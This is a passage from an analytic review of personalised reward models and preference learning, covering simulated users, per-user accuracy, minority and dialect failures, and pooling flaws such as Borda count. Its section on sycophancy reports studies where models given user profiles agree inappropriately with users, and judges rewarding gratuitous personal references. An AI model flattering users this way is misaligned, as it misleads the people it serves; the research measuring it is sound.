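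Suppose a simulated user gives 80% of the weight to one reward model and 20% to another. The first model scores response A at 5 and B at 3, while the second scores A at 1 and B at 6. A's weighted total is 4.2 and B's is 3.6, so the simulated user always picks A. A person whose utilities differed by 0.6 logits would pick A only 65% of the time. A perfect predictor would be right 100% of the time for the simulated user but only 65% of the time for the person, even though both prefer A by the same margin.

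Bose and colleagues made the task even easier by pairing each simulated user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which removes most close comparisons. Their pooled model scored 86 to 93%, depending on how much the simulated users disagreed, and LoRe scored 94 to 96%. The test also suits LoRe unusually well because each simulated user's score is a weighted average of shared scores, as LoRe assumes, and real people may not fit this formula.

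Predicting preferences also takes fewer choices for simulated users than for real people. In Dong and colleagues' test on new simulated users from PersonalLLM, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 choices and 85% with 100, while the pooled model reached 74%. On the human choices in TL;DR, GPO was less accurate than the pooled model even with the most data.

The designer also chooses how much simulated users disagree. In P-SOUPS, at least one simulated user disagreed with the others on every pair, while the TL;DR annotators disagreed on 49% of pairs. Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a testbed for developing methods, because asking people for new choices after every change would be impractical. They don't claim that these users closely resemble people. This is a reasonable use, but a gain on simulated users is only weak evidence of a gain on real ones.

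### Pairs built from people's stated needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is based on real people's needs but not their choices. It starts with 2,830 questions that people posted online, each with a description of what they wanted to know. Each question has a list of needs drawn from that description. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two responses to each question, one meant to meet the needs and one meant to avoid them. The benchmark treats the first response as the user's choice, though the user never saw either.

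In one case, a person with a problem at work needed advice about communicating with a supervisor. The "chosen" response encouraged a structured conversation, while the "rejected" one discussed technical matters instead.

No model was right more than 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% on arts, 76% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Developers have released stronger models since. More importantly, none of the general-purpose models in this test received any information about the user, so their scores show how accurately they can predict preferences from general judgment alone.

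General judgment scores well above 50% because many needs are common. For example, most people with a problem at work would benefit from advice about talking to their supervisor. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, with human raters scoring them 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The gap was much larger for meeting the user's needs, where the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

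When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of needs, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99%. Accuracy can be this high because the list determines the right answer, so a judge only has to check which response meets the needs. Changes in a person's mood and careless clicks don't affect the result. The gain of at least 22 points shows how much it helps to know what someone needs for a particular question. A system can usually infer much less than that from the person's past.

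Inferring users' needs from their past questions proved difficult. Adding the questions directly to the prompt made the general-purpose models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the questions into a list of likely needs, which reversed the loss and often raised accuracy above its original level. They also trained five kinds of reward model, including a pooled one, with and without information about the user's past. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, adding this information raised the pooled model's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 57.5% to 60.3%, and accuracy rose in 12 of 15 comparisons across the five methods and three subjects. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the pooled model's accuracy on the same questions fell from 71.2% to 68.6%, and accuracy rose in only 5 of 15 comparisons.

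## For which users do predictions fail?

An average accuracy of 65% could mean a system is right 65% of the time for everyone, or 90% of the time for half of users and 40% of the time for the rest. In the second case, users in the less accurate half would do better if the system recommended the opposite of what it predicts. We need each user's accuracy to tell the two cases apart, but most datasets have too few choices per person to measure it well.

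### Are the worst-predicted users just unlucky?

Cai and colleagues report that Meta Reward Modeling averaged about 65% accuracy on PRISM but did much worse for some users. Among seen users, its accuracy was 37.9% for the worst-predicted 10%, 43.4% for the worst 20% and 52.8% for the worst 50%. Existing methods scored even lower, and they too fell below the 50% expected from guessing on the hardest users. Cai and colleagues attribute this to unusual preferences, which those methods have no special way to handle.

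Cai and colleagues picked out the worst 10% of users by prediction accuracy on the test, so the group includes users whose predictions were wrong by chance. Its 37.9% accuracy is therefore lower than the users' true accuracy, and a developer who reversed every prediction for them would not be right 62% of the time. For example, if a system predicts every user with 65% accuracy and each user has six test pairs, about 12% of users will still have two or fewer correct predictions. The worst 10% will average 29%, although they are no harder to predict than anyone else.

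The table compares the reported figures with what luck alone would produce if every user's true accuracy were 65%.

| Users | Reported accuracy | Luck alone, 4 test pairs each | Luck alone, 6 test pairs each | Luck alone, 10 test pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 21% | 29% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 46% | 50% | 53% |

Cai and colleagues had about six conversations per user and kept half for testing, but they don't report how many pairs these contained. They followed the procedure of Bose and colleagues, who had about 3.8 choices per user in the training half, which suggests roughly four test pairs per user. But even six pairs would produce a worse tail than the reported one, so Cai and colleagues' users probably had more. The typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, half of which is nine or ten. With ten test pairs per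 user, luck alone reproduces the reported figures almost exactly, so it could explain the whole tail.

Luck also explains the differences between versions of the method in accuracy for the worst 10% of users. Without the learned starting weights, average accuracy falls to 63.1% and accuracy for the worst 10% falls to 35.9%. If every user's true accuracy were 63.1%, testing each on ten pairs would give an accuracy of 35.7% for the worst 10%. The method also gives badly predicted users more influence during training, but there is little sign that this helps them in particular. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points for the worst 10% of seen users and by 0.3 points for seen users as a whole.

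These results don't show that everyone is equally predictable. With ten test pairs each, luck alone gives users' scores a standard deviation of 15 points. If users' true accuracies also varied, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average for the worst 10% would be only a little over 1 point lower than from luck alone, which is too small a difference for data like these to detect.

The Reddit summaries in TL;DR are better suited to this question because the average annotator has nearly 1,900 test pairs, enough to reduce the chance error in measured accuracy to about 1 point. Cai and colleagues report that accuracy also drops sharply for the worst-predicted annotators on TL;DR. However, the worst 10% of the 40 annotators is only four people, and the data include anyone with at least 50 choices, so a few people who made few choices could cause the drop. A better test would identify the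 worst-predicted users on half of their test pairs and measure their accuracy on the other half.

### Equal accuracy across groups

Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM for clusters of similar users instead of individuals. Accuracy was almost the same when every cluster counted equally (65.2%) as it was overall (65.3%). The clusters ranged from 18 to 930 test pairs, with a median of 105, so P-GenRM did about as well on small clusters as on large ones.

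Accuracy in individual clusters ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce about 4.7 points for clusters of 105 pairs, so the data provide no evidence that accuracy truly differs between clusters. But SynthesizeMe, based on Llama 70B, seemed to do worse on small clusters, since its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.5% when every cluster counted equally.

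Despite this result, predictions may be very poor for some individuals, because a cluster's average can hide their errors. The clusters also depend on what P-GenRM infers about each user's preferences. If it is wrong about someone with unusual tastes, it puts that person's choices in the wrong cluster, where a few more errors hardly change the average. The check could therefore miss poor predictions for users with unusual tastes, which it is meant to detect.

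### Tastes that most users don't share

The clearest failures occur for simulated users whose tastes differ from the majority's. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested this on two datasets:

- **PersonalLLM:** The researchers simulated 100 users, nearly all of whom followed just one of ten existing reward models. They measured how often the other users agreed with each user's choices, and defined the minority as the 15 users with the lowest agreement.
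- **DSP:** Each prompt has responses in five styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% always preferred the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority consisted of three groups, each with 5% of users, who preferred the literary, entertainment or ordinary style.

Every user had 20 training pairs. PersonalLLM users also had 20 test pairs each, or 300 for the whole PersonalLLM minority, and the researchers chose that group by its tastes rather than its test scores. For both reasons, bad luck is a much less likely explanation here than on PRISM.

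| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| VPL | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| Model with a learned code for each user | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| The same, with extra weight on the minority | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |
| Model trained further on the minority only | 87% | 74% | 83% | 49% |

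Ranking styles by popularity explains the pooled model's 31% on DSP. Each test pair sets the user's favourite style against one of the other four at random. A model that ranks by popularity always puts the academic and business styles above a minority user's favourite, and puts another minority style above it half of the time on average, so it is right for minority users only 25% of the time. VPL and GPO did hardly better, so they must have made little use of the information they had about each user.

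PAFO tries to help the minority without making predictions worse for anyone else, which economists call a Pareto improvement. It works in three steps:

1. It trains a personalised model on everyone's choices. This model tends to fit the majority best, so it serves as the majority's specialist.
2. It trains a copy further on minority users' choices to make a minority specialist.
3. It trains a final model, starting from the minority specialist, to match both the recorded choices and the predictions of the right specialist for each user.

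The final step minimises

α × (−log P of the recorded choice) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the specialist's probability)

where α is between 0 and 1. The specialist's probability adds information because it shows how strong a preference is, whereas a recorded choice shows only its direction. PAFO uses the group labels only in training, so the final model can score responses without knowing which group a user belongs to.

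In one test, a user with literary tastes preferred a rhyming answer about job hunting to a businesslike one. The personalised model that PAFO builds on gave the rhyming answer a 2% chance of being preferred, while PAFO gave it 66%.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues report that PAFO raises minority accuracy over the pooled model by 18 points on PersonalLLM and 43 on DSP. Most of that gain comes from giving each user a learned code, and PAFO itself adds just under 5 points on each dataset. On PersonalLLM, PAFO beats the version that gives the minority extra weight by only 5 of 300 test pairs. That version was also a weak baseline, because the largest extra weight the researchers tried was 1.3, which raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to just 19%.

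When a developer can tell which group a user belongs to, it may be simpler to send minority users to their specialist model and everyone else to the general model. Based on the last row of the table, this would give 87% for the minority and 89% for everyone else on PersonalLLM. The minority result is better than that of any single model that also serves the majority well. Predicting the preferences of users with a rare taste therefore calls for a different model and more choices from people who share that taste. Collecting more choices from a random sample of users would mostly add data about the majority.

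It isn't clear how many real users disagree with the majority on most response pairs. One of Dong and colleagues' simulated users did, but none of their five human annotators did.

### Dialect

A reward model can also fail because of how a text is written. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, leaving out those about programming, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and both responses from mainstream American English into African American Language.

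All 17 models became less accurate, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal, but after translation it preferred a response that gave a PIN.

The translations may explain part of the drop. Speakers of African American Language who checked some of the translation rules said that the rules preserved meaning well, but rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The models also scored the mainstream version of a response 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than its machine translation. This pattern mostly disappeared with pairs of texts that people had written or translated: six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, and nine scored the African American Language versions higher. Those texts had no prompts,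 so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that awkward translation accounts for much of the difference in scores between the dialects.

Mire and colleagues also kept the original preference labels rather than asking speakers of the dialect which responses they preferred. The 4 points measure how much a change of wording disrupts a general reward model, not how badly the model predicts these speakers' choices. Personalisation is the wrong remedy, because a user's past choices are of little use to a model that misjudges the text it scores. It would be better to train the shared model on more prompts and choices from people who write in the dialect.

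### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 US demographic groups. The survey had 493 questions on subjects such as politics, science and relationships. Elle treated each possible answer as a response, then converted the model's scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of answer c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all answers

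For questions whose answers have an order, the alignment between a model and a group is

1 − (distance between their shares) / (number of answers − 1)

averaged over the questions. The distance is the smallest average number of steps that people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. For example, suppose a group divides 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four answers, and a model gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The distance is 1 step, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

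The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups, from most to least aligned, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models aligned most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and less closely with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Describing the group in the prompt hardly changed the results and often made alignment worse. Most of the data are from 2024, so newer reward models may favour different groups.

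The formula could also partly explain the ranking of groups. A reward model whose scores barely differ between answers gives every answer nearly the same share. It will then seem closest to the most evenly divided groups, even if it doesn't favour any group's opinions.

Alignment is also different from predictive accuracy. As with GPO's predictions of survey answers, a model can match an evenly divided group perfectly and still predict only half of its members' choices correctly. Accuracy can also be higher when the match is worse. If 90% of a group choose one of two answers and a reward model gives that answer a share of 70%, the alignment is 0.8, but the model predicts 90% of members' choices correctly. A model can also match a group's political opinions and still mispredict whether its members like long answers. Elle's results are a reason to check which opinions a reward model encourages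 when developers train a chatbot on it, but they don't show whose choices it predicts badly.

### Too few choices, or inconsistent ones

Results differ on whether predictions are worse for new users. In Bose and colleagues' test on PRISM, PAL was right 70.8% of the time for users seen in training but only 59.0% for unseen users, below the pooled model's 61.0%. VPL was right 64.6% of the time for seen users and 58.2% for unseen users. When Cai and colleagues reran both methods, the gaps were less than 1 point, so a new user who supplies as many choices as everyone else may be at little disadvantage.

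A more likely problem is that a user has made very few choices, as P-GenRM's poor results with one or two past choices suggest. For such users, it is best to rely on the pooled model at first and personalise gradually as they make more choices. A system with a good starting point does this automatically if it doesn't adjust its predictions too much after each choice.

If a user chooses inconsistently, there is a limit to how accurately anyone can predict their choices (the noise ceiling), and more data can't raise it. Prediction errors alone don't show whether a user is inconsistent or has firm but unusual tastes, but asking the user to judge some pairs again would help. Someone who picks the response they prefer 60% of the time will repeat about 52% of their choices, while someone who picks it 90% of the time will repeat about 82%. A better model could improve predictions for the consistent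 user, but personalisation would do little for the inconsistent one.

### Users whose responses all get the same score

A personalised reward model can also fail by giving nearly the same score to every response generated for a user. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, found this when they tested whether a reward model could pick the best of up to 30 texts that a language model had written in a user's style, including headlines, abstracts and product reviews. They measured quality by how many words and phrases each text shared with the user's own text, and did not ask anyone to choose between responses.

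Zhang and He trained a separate reward model for each user and compared these models with a pooled one. On product reviews, the separate models picked worse texts, even though their scores had a slightly higher average correlation with true quality (0.43 compared with 0.40). For 5 of the 20 users in the test, the correlation was below 0.1, and Zhang and He describe the scores as nearly constant. With the pooled model, no user's correlation was below 0.1.

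On headlines, predictions failed for the users whose training texts varied least in quality. If a user's texts nearly all have similar quality scores, a model can keep its errors small by predicting the average score every time. These users may not lose much from poor predictions, since picking the wrong text matters less when the texts are about equally good.

Zhang and He's solution is a reward model that predicts both a score, μ, and a variance, σ², which represents its uncertainty. For a text with true quality y, training minimises

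½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Each text's influence on the predicted score is its error divided by σ². If the error is 0.2 and σ² is 0.01, the influence is 20. Raising σ² to 0.04, the value that minimises the penalty for an error of that size, reduces the influence to 5. Texts that the model can't fit therefore have less influence, so it can learn more from the rest. Averaged over five tasks, the share of users with a correlation below 0.1 fell from 15% to zero.

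These users had the longest histories in each dataset, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why predictions fail for them. They need a different model, either one that allows for uncertainty or the pooled one. A developer can find them by checking how much the scores vary between responses to the same prompt, which doesn't require asking for more choices.

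## Do users get better responses when a system predicts their preferences?

Predicting users' preferences accurately does not guarantee them better responses. The responses the system can choose from may all be alike, or the user may hardly care which one they get. Users benefit if they prefer the personalised response to the one they would have received anyway. Simulations suggest that they often would, but few studies have asked real users.

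### Simulated gains from choosing among responses

Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates of Arena users' tastes to calculate how much a platform could gain by choosing a response for each user. They collected one response from each of ten models to each of 4,916 Arena prompts, then drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution of tastes. They used their choice model to calculate the utility of every response for every simulated user. As a baseline, they used a platform that always serves Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility of the ten.

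The first simulated system is given the prompt and the ten responses but no information about the user, so it picks the response that the average user would like best. On 61% of prompts this is Gemini's response, which counts as a 50% chance of winning. On the other 39%, its choice beats Gemini's 59% of the time, for an overall win rate of 54%.

When the system also has the user's exact tastes, the win rate rises to 65%. The system replaces Gemini's response 71% of the time, and the user prefers the replacement in 71% of those cases. The average gain over the baseline rises from 0.25 to 0.81 logits, so 69% of the total gain comes from having the user's tastes.

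Some of this gain comes from having ten responses to choose from, even if they don't come from different models. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so Fradkin and colleagues repeated the simulation with ten responses from Gemini alone. Using ten different models was better than using Gemini alone only when the system had information about the user (65% compared with 61%), and was slightly worse otherwise (54% compared with 56%). Even with user information, ten responses from Gemini provided about two thirds of the gain.

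A real platform would have to learn users' tastes. In each round of another simulation, the platform showed the user the response it currently estimated to be best and one from another model chosen at random, then updated its estimates from the user's choice. After ten choices, the platform had closed 29% of the gap between the systems with and without user information, and after 40 it had closed 58%. These results are close to a best case, because the platform started with the correct distribution of tastes and the correct formula for how users choose.

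Generating ten responses to serve one also takes a lot of compute. A platform can avoid this by choosing a model before generating any responses, but it then has to predict what each model would write. A model chosen using the prompt and 40 past choices wins only 54% of the time.

The last approach, steering, is to tell a model what the user likes. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out emoji. Gemini then answered 100 prompts for each of 100 simulated users. The table compares all these approaches.

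| Information about the user | What the system does | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | Picks from one response by each of ten models | 54% |
| 40 past choices | Picks from one response by each of ten models | 60% |
| Exact tastes | Picks from one response by each of ten models | 65% |
| None | Picks from ten Gemini responses | 56% |
| Exact tastes | Picks from ten Gemini responses | 61% |
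| None | Picks a model before it answers | 50% |
| 40 past choices | Picks a model before it answers | 54% |
| Exact tastes | Picks a model before it answers | 56% |
| Exact tastes | Steers Gemini | 68% |
| Exact tastes | Picks a model before it answers, then steers it | 72% |
| Exact tastes | Picks from steered and unsteered responses by six models | 77% |

Steering a model with instructions based on a user's tastes takes few resources, and it still works fairly well when those tastes are estimated. Instructions based on tastes estimated from 40 choices achieved 63% of the gain from instructions based on exact tastes.

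However, no person voted on any of these responses. The same estimates determine both what the system serves and how much the simulated user likes it. If a simulated user likes links, the instructions ask for links, and the choice model then adds utility to any response that has one, even if the link is broken. Links account for 42% of the gain from steering Gemini. If links added no utility for any user, steering would win 61% of the time.

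The PRISM study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu makes it plausible that only half of the estimated variance in tastes is lasting. If so, the gain from knowing the user would also shrink, from 0.56 logits to at most 0.4.

### When users vote on responses tailored to them

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their method of fitting personal weights on shared features, on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between responses in 15 pairs, and PReF used these choices to estimate their weights. In the next 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that response personalised for the volunteer, who didn't know that the task had changed. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 choices were independent, which suggests that some volunteers benefited much more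 than others.

People could also prefer a personalised response because it is better for everyone. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants compared responses from an ordinary assistant with responses personalised for synthetic users they knew nothing about. They preferred the personalised response 62% of the time, which can't have been because they recognised that it suited the user.

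To measure how much knowing the user helps, researchers should also test responses tailored to someone else. Fradkin and colleagues did this in their simulation, where steered responses won 68% of the time under the intended user's tastes but only 49% under the average user's, so the simulated gain comes from matching responses to the individual user's tastes.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports a related test with app screens instead of text. Participants described their tastes in writing and judged eight pairs of screens. A system then generated new screens using the written description, preferences learned from the eight choices, or no information about the participant, and participants compared the results. Screens based on the choices had the highest win rate, and they ranked first in 97% of random resamples of the participants. Eight choices may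 reveal something that people leave out when they describe their own tastes, at least in visual design.

### When systems use facts about the user

Many assistants personalise in another way, by extracting facts about users from past conversations, storing them, and adding them to later prompts. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested each stage of this process using 550 real conversations from 50 users and the judgments of paid annotators.

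In the first stage, a language model extracted lasting attributes of the user, such as "user is a Java developer". Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Over half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations. For example, the model inferred from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In other cases, it mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter. A small model trained on the annotators' judgments could flag such errors, and correcting them raised the share of acceptable attributes from 58% to above 90% in a small test.

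The second stage was to decide which attributes should affect the response to a new prompt. Annotators marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while language models marked 40 to 60%. For example, one model marked being creative as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

In the third stage, five models wrote responses using only the attributes that most annotators considered relevant, which removed the errors of the first two stages. Three annotators compared these with generic responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than the generic ones, but the average rating was 3.18, so personalisation seemed to help very slightly overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did best, but the ranking of the five models is uncertain because there were only 80 pairs of responses in total.

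Language models that judged the same pairs gave higher ratings, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. Several gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a user's attribute, such as those opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions hardly affected annotators' ratings. The models that made them most often in their own responses also tended to reward them most as judges. Training an assistant on these judges' scores could therefore produce more of this phrasing without benefiting users.

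Zhang, Liu and August also trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. The models predicted the ratings poorly, but not much worse than another person would have. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, and a fourth annotator who agreed with the others to the same extent would correlate with the average of the three at about 0.44.

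### Personalised research reports

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked users to judge results made for them. Their system, MyScholarQA, answers a research question with a long report on the scientific literature. It infers a profile of the user from papers the user selects, then proposes actions to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a certain method. The user can edit both the profile and the actions before the system writes the report.

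In tests with simulated users, language models acting as judges chose the system's personalised actions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in a preliminary study, five real users liked the two kinds of action about equally. All five preferred the personalised report to a generic one, though they had helped to shape it.

The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the system. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, counting profile statements, proposed actions and the way the reports carried them out. The interviews included no generic reports for comparison, so this figure doesn't show whether the system's reports were better.

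The complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automated tests had missed. Some profile statements applied habits from one paper to all of a person's work, like the overgeneralised attributes in the WildChat data. Proposed actions were often so specific that following them would have left out useful material, and parts of the reports were too vague. Balepur and colleagues also asked four language models to predict which outputs users had disliked. None did significantly better than always guessing "satisfied", which was right two thirds of the time.

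### Why the simulations look better

A simulated win rate of 68% and human ratings close to neutral may both be correct, because they concern different kinds of personalisation. A preference for short answers applies to nearly every response, and a model can easily follow an instruction to be brief. Knowing that a user is a Java developer doesn't help with most questions. Even when it is relevant, the model has to work out how it should change the answer, and the information may be wrong.

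The studies also differed in who judged the responses. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, annotators rated responses written for strangers. They could tell when a personal reference was awkward, but not whether the user would have enjoyed the response. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, an average person would have seen no benefit in the steered responses either, although the intended users saw one. Strangers who rate responses could therefore miss a real benefit to the user.

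This doesn't confirm the gain seen in simulation. The closest test with real people is still Shenfeld and colleagues' study of 28 volunteers. It supports a benefit from matching responses to the preferences a system has learned, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

### Does personalisation make models more sycophantic?

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear when they should hear something else. A system that learns from votes may become sycophantic if people vote for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people do this in three collections of human choices. On Arena, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 28% of pairs and less in 20%. In Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal, at 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest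 when the user was right. One exception was invalid moral claims on Arena, where users chose the more agreeable response more often, by 23 percentage points.

Giving a model information about the user can have a larger effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 requests each on average. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on posts to a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile summarising those conversations. GPT-4o classified a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

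| Model | Sycophantic responses without user information | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

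The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may have caused some of the increase. Some models also became more agreeable after a long conversation unrelated to the student, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Part of the effect of past conversations in the table therefore comes from having more text in the prompt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these causes better. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users and labelled the claim in each message by whether a model should agree with it. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while another user's profile had little effect. A long technical conversation lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. The increase therefore depends on the profile fitting the user, not on the extra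 text or the presence of a profile.

The effect was positive for all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. These figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers designed each message to elicit agreement with that particular user. But the tiny effect on some models in both studies suggests that developers can personalise responses without making them much more sycophantic.

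Personalisation can be hard to distinguish from sycophancy. Jain and colleagues also had the students rate explanations of political topics that models wrote with and without access to the students' past conversations. On average, access to the conversations didn't bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. But when a model could infer those views very accurately, its explanations moved closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A preference predictor might score these explanations higher, even though they would be worse for a student who wanted a balanced explanation.

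### Other costs

A choice between two responses also can't show how personalisation affects people over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, and others used one personalised with either their earlier conversations or a survey. People with personalised models differed from those with the ordinary model in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

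Dong and colleagues found safety losses after training on conflicting preferences. Personalization can also make individual responses less accurate. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without a user profile. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions whose answers didn't depend on the user.

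Profiles also seemed to narrow the advice that models gave. A language model identified the options that would be useful to each user. Responses written without a profile included an average of 81% of these options, compared with 43% for responses written with one. Some of this narrowing may be desirable, since a user may want three well-chosen suggestions instead of ten. The size of the loss is also doubtful, because the researchers' own regression estimates it at only 5.5 points.

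Wang, Wu and colleagues also report that profiles made irrelevant personal references much more common. Some increase is inevitable, because a model without a profile has no personal details to mention. Irrelevant references were the easiest problem to reduce. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether it needed the user's information, its score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 16% to 91%, while the share of useful options it included rose only from 31% to 39%.

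## What should one model do when its users disagree?

Personalisation requires information about the user, which a developer may not have or may not want to use. The alternative is to give everyone the same response. When tastes differ, some users will inevitably get a response they like less than another. But a pooled reward model can do worse than this, by picking a response with lower average utility across users than another response.

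### How pooling picks the wrong response

Suppose 70% of users favour response A by 1 logit and 30% favour response B by 4. Users in the majority choose A 73% of the time and those in the minority 2% of the time, so A wins 51.7% of votes. A pooled model fitted to these votes gives A a lead of 0.07 logits. But B's average utility is higher by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 logits.

The votes understate the minority's preference because someone who favours B by 4 logits already picks it 98% of the time and can't go much higher. If the minority favoured B by 40 logits, A would still win 51.2% of the votes. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the loss in average utility has no upper limit. It also shows that if the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, each user's influence on a pooled model is proportional to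 the average of p(1 − p), where p is the user's chance of choosing the first response in a pair. For the pair above, p(1 − p) is 0.20 for a majority user and 0.02 for a minority user, so pooling gives the least weight to the users with the strongest preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot that a company trains on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps most users a little but deprives a few of information they need to afford college.

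A majority of users can prefer the response with lower average utility only when their preferences are milder than the minority's. Preferences for accuracy may fit this pattern. In the three-type version of Fradkin and colleagues' model, 17% of Arena users gave accuracy more than five times the average weight, and everyone else gave it far less than average. Suppose response B is more accurate than response A, and the difference is worth 1 logit to the average user. A is longer, which is worth 0.6 logits to every user. B's average utility is then 0.4 logits higher, but A wins about 51% of the votes.

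### Borda count

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on which responses people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair equally common, and a model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the best-fitting scores predict the right total number of wins for each response, so a response with more wins gets a higher score.

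Borda count is a voting rule with well-known faults. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that it can pass over a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60% of users always prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% always prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the pooled model ranks B first.

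It also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that direct preference optimization has the same problem. In one example with three responses, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, even with unlimited votes.

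They also object that Borda count promotes mediocrity. Suppose there are three equally common types of user. The first favours long summaries over medium ones by 3 logits, and medium ones over short ones by 1. The second favours short summaries over medium ones by 3, and medium ones over long ones by 1. The third favours medium summaries over both others by 1. Medium summaries win 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so Borda count ranks them first, even though short and long summaries each have an average utility 0.33 logits higher.

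Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next car. Borda count ranked a middle answer first, while average utility was highest for "not at all likely". This is weak evidence about chatbots, because people were describing their own plans and did not need to agree on one answer.

### Knowing who cast each vote

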